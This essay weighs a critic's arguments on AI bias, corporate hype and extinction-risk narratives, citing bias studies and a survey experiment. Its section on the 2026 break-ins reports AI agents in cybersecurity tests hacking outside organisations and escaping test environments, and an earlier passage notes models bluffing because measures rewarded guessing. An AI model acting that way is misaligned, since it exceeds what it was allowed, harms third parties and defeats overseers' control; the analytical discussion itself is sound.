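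In hiring, the direction of the bias has changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of matched candidates each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and one model is a small sample of those from 2023. In loan decisions, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also reports that two models favoured applicants from racial minorities without mentioning race as a reason in their explanations.

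Old prejudices may remain inside a model even when its decisions look fair, rather than simply returning in each new generation, as Williams suggests. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 and found no racial difference in its decisions. But inside the model, the difference between its representations of applicants with Black and white names grew from layer to layer. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it back at a sensitive layer, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions in one direction. This shows that someone could make the model discriminate, not that it does so in ordinary use. Retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters was enough to make it consistently biased.

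Bias can also move to a part of the job that an approval test does not cover. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage paperwork, seven models had to identify bank transfers from abroad. They labelled 15.7% of transfers from people with English names as foreign, compared with 52.9% for people with Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters.

The choice of model sometimes seems to matter more than the person it judges. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young (2026) found no difference by race or sex in decisions about opioids, though the first of the two experiments could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points. But the same reference patient received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

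The evidence supports a moderate version of Williams's view. Technical work has changed how models treat people, and in some tests it has removed the gap between groups entirely. But people disagree about what fair treatment is, and neither technical work nor more training data can settle that. Gao and colleagues think a hiring system should favour neither group, while someone who wants to make up for past discrimination might welcome a small preference for Black applicants.

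### Aims that nobody chose

Alignment researchers also ask whose values a system should follow, and Williams's criticism is useful to them on that question. Bowen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Atari and colleagues, who gave language models psychological tests and found that their answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. A developer who talks about "human values" could easily mean the values of that group.

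These researchers also worry that a system may learn to do whatever scores well in training, including things that not even its developers wanted. Developers reward behaviour that scores well on some measure, but the measure never captures exactly what they want.

Invented birthdays are a small example. No developer wanted them, but the tests rewarded guessing. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models ranked candidates slightly higher when they were listed first. This effect was at least as large as any racial difference in the rankings, and it is hard to name a human value behind it. Such cases don't show that a machine would seek power or harm anyone, but they refute the "never" in Williams's claim.

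He could reply that careless measures reflect their makers' values too. A company that cares about efficiency and league tables will release a model that bluffs. This explains why companies tolerate the problem, and it may explain some of the recklessness behind the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. But it doesn't explain the behaviour itself, because a charity with admirable values would get the same bluffing if it scored its model the same way.

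Williams's own story of the djinn, who grants a wish so faithfully that it goes wrong, describes this problem well. The person making the wish may want something entirely good but word it imprecisely, and better values would not help with that. More precise wording, in turn, would not help the victims of someone who wished for something cruel.

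## Whether talk of powerful AI diverts attention from present harms

Williams thinks the way companies describe AI is itself harmful. In "On Bullshit Engines' Politics", he argues that exaggerated accounts of the technology help its makers avoid blame and set the terms on which everyone else uses it. Other critics go further and say that warnings of human extinction serve the same purpose, but that claim needs evidence that Williams does not supply.

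### How hype becomes control

The term "AI" is so vague that a company can describe almost any product as immensely capable. Supposed critics then repeat the exaggeration. According to Williams, this hype lets companies claim to have built something extremely powerful over which they have "no responsibility or control". They gain prestige from the claimed power and can blame the machine when something goes wrong.

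If people believe the technology is inevitable, the only choice left is who builds it, and each company says it had better be the one. Williams's example is the argument that American firms must build AI so that the United States, not China, controls the market. Once people accept this, the builders can tell them how things have to be. He calls the result "paradigmatic capture", in which whoever controls how people think about, research, build and use a technology can decide how everyone else engages with it.

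Williams draws most of his examples from ordinary business. Companies say they can't do their work without copyrighted material, which treats taking it without permission as the only option. His most telling example is watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as machine-made. AI companies called them completely infeasible, but it later emerged that OpenAI had a system that could identify its own model's text with 99.9% accuracy, unless a person had heavily edited it. Williams advises people to notice when a company switches from calling a safeguard impossible to complaining about its cost.

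The watermark case supports Williams well, because the industry denied having a means of control when one of its leading firms had one. His complaint about exaggerated power is less convincing now. Systems that prove open mathematical conjectures are powerful by any ordinary standard, and a critic who says so in 2026 isn't just repeating an advertisement. But calling a system powerful and hard to control doesn't excuse the people who built it, and gives a reason for better safeguards.

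### What the hype hides

Williams says that AI companies promote new nuclear power to draw attention away from their water use and carbon emissions. In *Failures of “AI” Promise*, he cites research projecting that AI's demand for energy and water will undo several years of the tech sector's climate gains and keep Google, Amazon and Meta from meeting their carbon and water goals. Those projections leave out the resources needed to build the data centres.

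Promises about future AI can deflect the same complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) quote Hassabis as saying, when asked about energy, that what AI gives back, even for the climate alone, will far outweigh what it consumes. Nobody can yet check whether he is right, and data centres are already using the energy.

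Hype hides workers more directly when companies credit their labour to machines. Williams says companies have claimed advances in machine vision and reinforcement learning when they had passed the work to exploited people in poorer countries, and that some of this work is very damaging to mental health. He cites a Time report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic.

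People exaggerate how accurate facial recognition is. The systems detect dark skin poorly, and police use them with databases full of misidentified Black people. Williams reports that Black people make up the vast majority of those whom police wrongly identify and arrest as a result. This can happen without anyone involved believing in superintelligence, as long as an officer believes that software is objective because it consists of mathematics and code.

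The loss of shared knowledge is harder to measure. Williams describes people who learn that an image is AI-generated and reply that the story it illustrates may still be real. The image was the evidence for the story, so they are judging the story by how it makes them feel. He also cites studies in which heavy reliance on AI weakened critical thinking. He argues that authoritarians benefit from the confusion because they can hide their intentions and pass responsibility to the AI systems.

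### Extinction warnings as a diversion

The stronger diversion claim is about the fear of extinction, which none of these harms depends on. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that Gebru regards the story of AI as an existential threat as a diversion tactic used by people who invest heavily in AI companies. She and Torres make a similar complaint about "safety" language in their joint paper. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that doomsday stories encourage nations to race and let a narrow group of executives dominate the debate.

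Williams's argument supports only the claim that hype about AI's power helps companies. To support the stronger claim that talk of powerful AI diverts attention from present harms, he would also have to show that extinction warnings work as hype and that they relieve companies of responsibility. Both are doubtful, because a warning may frighten investors as easily as attract them, and people who say a product could kill everyone usually want the law to restrain its maker. He would also have to show that the attention these warnings attract comes at the expense of present harms. But concern is not a fixed quantity, and someone who starts worrying about AI for one reason may go on to find other reasons.

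Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument in a similar way. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction is supposed to increase investment, give executives control of policy debates, let companies focus discussion on the future, and lead politicians to legislate for the future. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the funding and the fear. Executives were already powerful, and those in the tobacco and energy industries used their power to play risks down.

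They conclude that the diversion claim is largely unsupported, but allow that some distraction may occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. They offer plausible alternative explanations, which show that the critics have not proved their case, but they do not measure how much distraction there is.

### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read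 nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had diverted concern from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the headlines' effect on those ratings.

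| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so these findings are adjusted for the number of tests. The only sign of diversion is the 0.42-point fall in the second study. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group of that third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

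This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It cannot settle the dispute, because reading five headlines once is a weak substitute for years of news coverage. A participant can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas foundations and legislatures must divide limited money and time between them. Hoes is suitably cautious in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

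Extinction may also be a poor subject for distracting the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that campaigns about it have not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages dealt with everyday subjects such as jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaign and policy organisations, which have a practical interest in knowing what persuades people.

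### Money and law

The diversion claim looks stronger for funding. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for its work on existential risk from AI. Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's funding for alignment-focused AI safety research at $336 million. They also describe how funding can lead to influence. In 2022, an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

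These facts show that people worried about extinction have money and access. They would show diversion only if the money, or the senator's time, would otherwise have gone to problems such as wrongful arrests or the treatment of data workers. Some of that money or time might have gone to causes unrelated to AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding and that public interest in the subject has held steady or grown. But steady funding can still fall behind the growth of the industry these organisations try to monitor.

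Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the extinction narrative already shapes law and policy, diverting attention from present harms. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which published that warning, also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from advanced models. Critics said the bill steered American debate towards speculative threats.

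SB 1047 is a poor example of companies escaping responsibility, however. Bareis and colleagues themselves say it would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large technology companies legally liable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which dealt with catastrophic risks, in 2024, partly because it might burden California's AI companies, but he signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

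Bareis and colleagues have better evidence about scholarship. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the political, economic and material conditions that AI depends on, such as who owns the infrastructure. The papers tended to portray AI as an autonomous agent. This is close to what Williams would expect, because describing AI as acting on its own leaves out the company behind it. But the review covers only academic writing up to September 2024, so it can't show whether that writing led legislators to neglect present harms.

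Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues take a middle position. They take long-term risks seriously and think that work on present and future harms could inform each other, but they say this becomes impossible when longtermists let expected future lives outweigh any present harm. That is a fair objection to anyone who reasons this way, but it doesn't address the fears of the many people who, as Brennan points out, worry about AI within their own lifetimes. Loi and colleagues are closer to Williams when they complain that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable discuss how to align it and stop asking what kinds of AI they want.

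Loi and colleagues also call extinction a convenient worry for business. They argue that companies face no near-term financial consequences, because profits will continue if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't. Their claim about near-term consequences was plausible in September 2025 but soon stopped being true.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for an internal cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found and used a previously unknown vulnerability in Hugging Face's systems. They had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to a Reuters investigation described in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on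 a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026).

Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In September, the company disclosed a fourth case. Its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

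These agents broke into real organisations, so loss of control has already caused some harm. Critics can no longer treat all worries about it as speculative, in contrast to bias or surveillance. But the break-ins were very far from causing extinction, and a model can break into a computer to finish a test without seeking power.

Williams could reply that these were failures of identifiable companies. OpenAI chose to relax the safeguards, ran the test and failed to notice the escape. Yet it said its technology had "acted on its own", in the words of ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026). That is almost exactly the combination of great power and no responsibility that he warns about. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue", saying "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker,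 *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The reply is right about who should answer for the damage, but it does not remove the danger. The agent pursued its task far beyond what the researchers intended, which is what people who fear loss of control have long predicted. Swoboda and colleagues identify a weakness in such arguments. If every accident counts as a human failing, it is true but uninformative to say that correcting human failings would prevent accidents. Somebody still has to find out how agents escape from test environments, and the diversion claim implies that such work is a distraction.

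Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar incident in a test by a public body, the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. The institute has no AI model to sell, so commercial hype is unlikely to explain why it reported the incident.

The American government first responded with a self-regulatory accord, which leading technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September. But the next day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, said it would investigate companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls this the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI and the warnings about existential risk. In October, the agency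 subpoenaed both companies, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency's demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials.

The accord fits the critics' prediction that executives would use the debate to argue for regulating themselves. The investigation counts against it, because alarm about runaway agents was followed by an official inquiry into how companies protect and advertise to their customers. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and design changes to its models. Worry about loss of control can therefore cost a company money now. But Anthropic also expects disproportionate government scrutiny, so the inquiry may be partly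 political. Curi's demands include nothing about water use, data workers or facial recognition.

### Williams's remedies

Williams wants more regulation at every level of government, so the investigation suits him better than the accord. He is encouraged by the response to a January 2024 robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission ruled against such calls in February, and by late September the man responsible faced a $6 million fine. Regulators can move quickly when there is a specific harm and an obvious culprit, but the loss of shared knowledge has no single culprit and will be much harder to regulate. Williams also wants institutions to deal with AI's demonstrated problems before they introduce it in schools and workplaces.

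Williams asks for freely given, informed consent from the people whose information trains a system and from the people it is used on. Making a model open source does not solve the problem if the developer took the data without permission. A developer could get consent for a collection of licensed books, but getting it for the whole internet would be far harder, because a single email may contain information about several people. The break-in at Hugging Face also violated this principle, since the company never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. But preventing another break-in would require secure test environments and close monitoring, which Williams does not propose.

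Williams thinks public education should teach how AI systems work and what they cannot do, not just how to use them. He says people who learn how developers build these systems, and how much water and energy the systems need, become more resistant to having AI forced on them. A good course would have to explain just as frankly what the systems can do. A student who had learned only that chatbots produce bullshit would be badly prepared for one that can prove a theorem or break into a company's computers.

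Williams also wants a wider range of people to shape the technology. In the chapter he mentions "situated knowledge" (what people know because of their position in society), and in his dissertation he calls more directly for disabled people to lead work on the devices they use. Someone arrested because of a false facial recognition match might want the technology to be more accurate, or might want the police to stop using it. Engineers whose job is to improve the matching have little reason to ask whether anyone should build such a system at all. Williams considers this perhaps the most crucial question about any AI tool.
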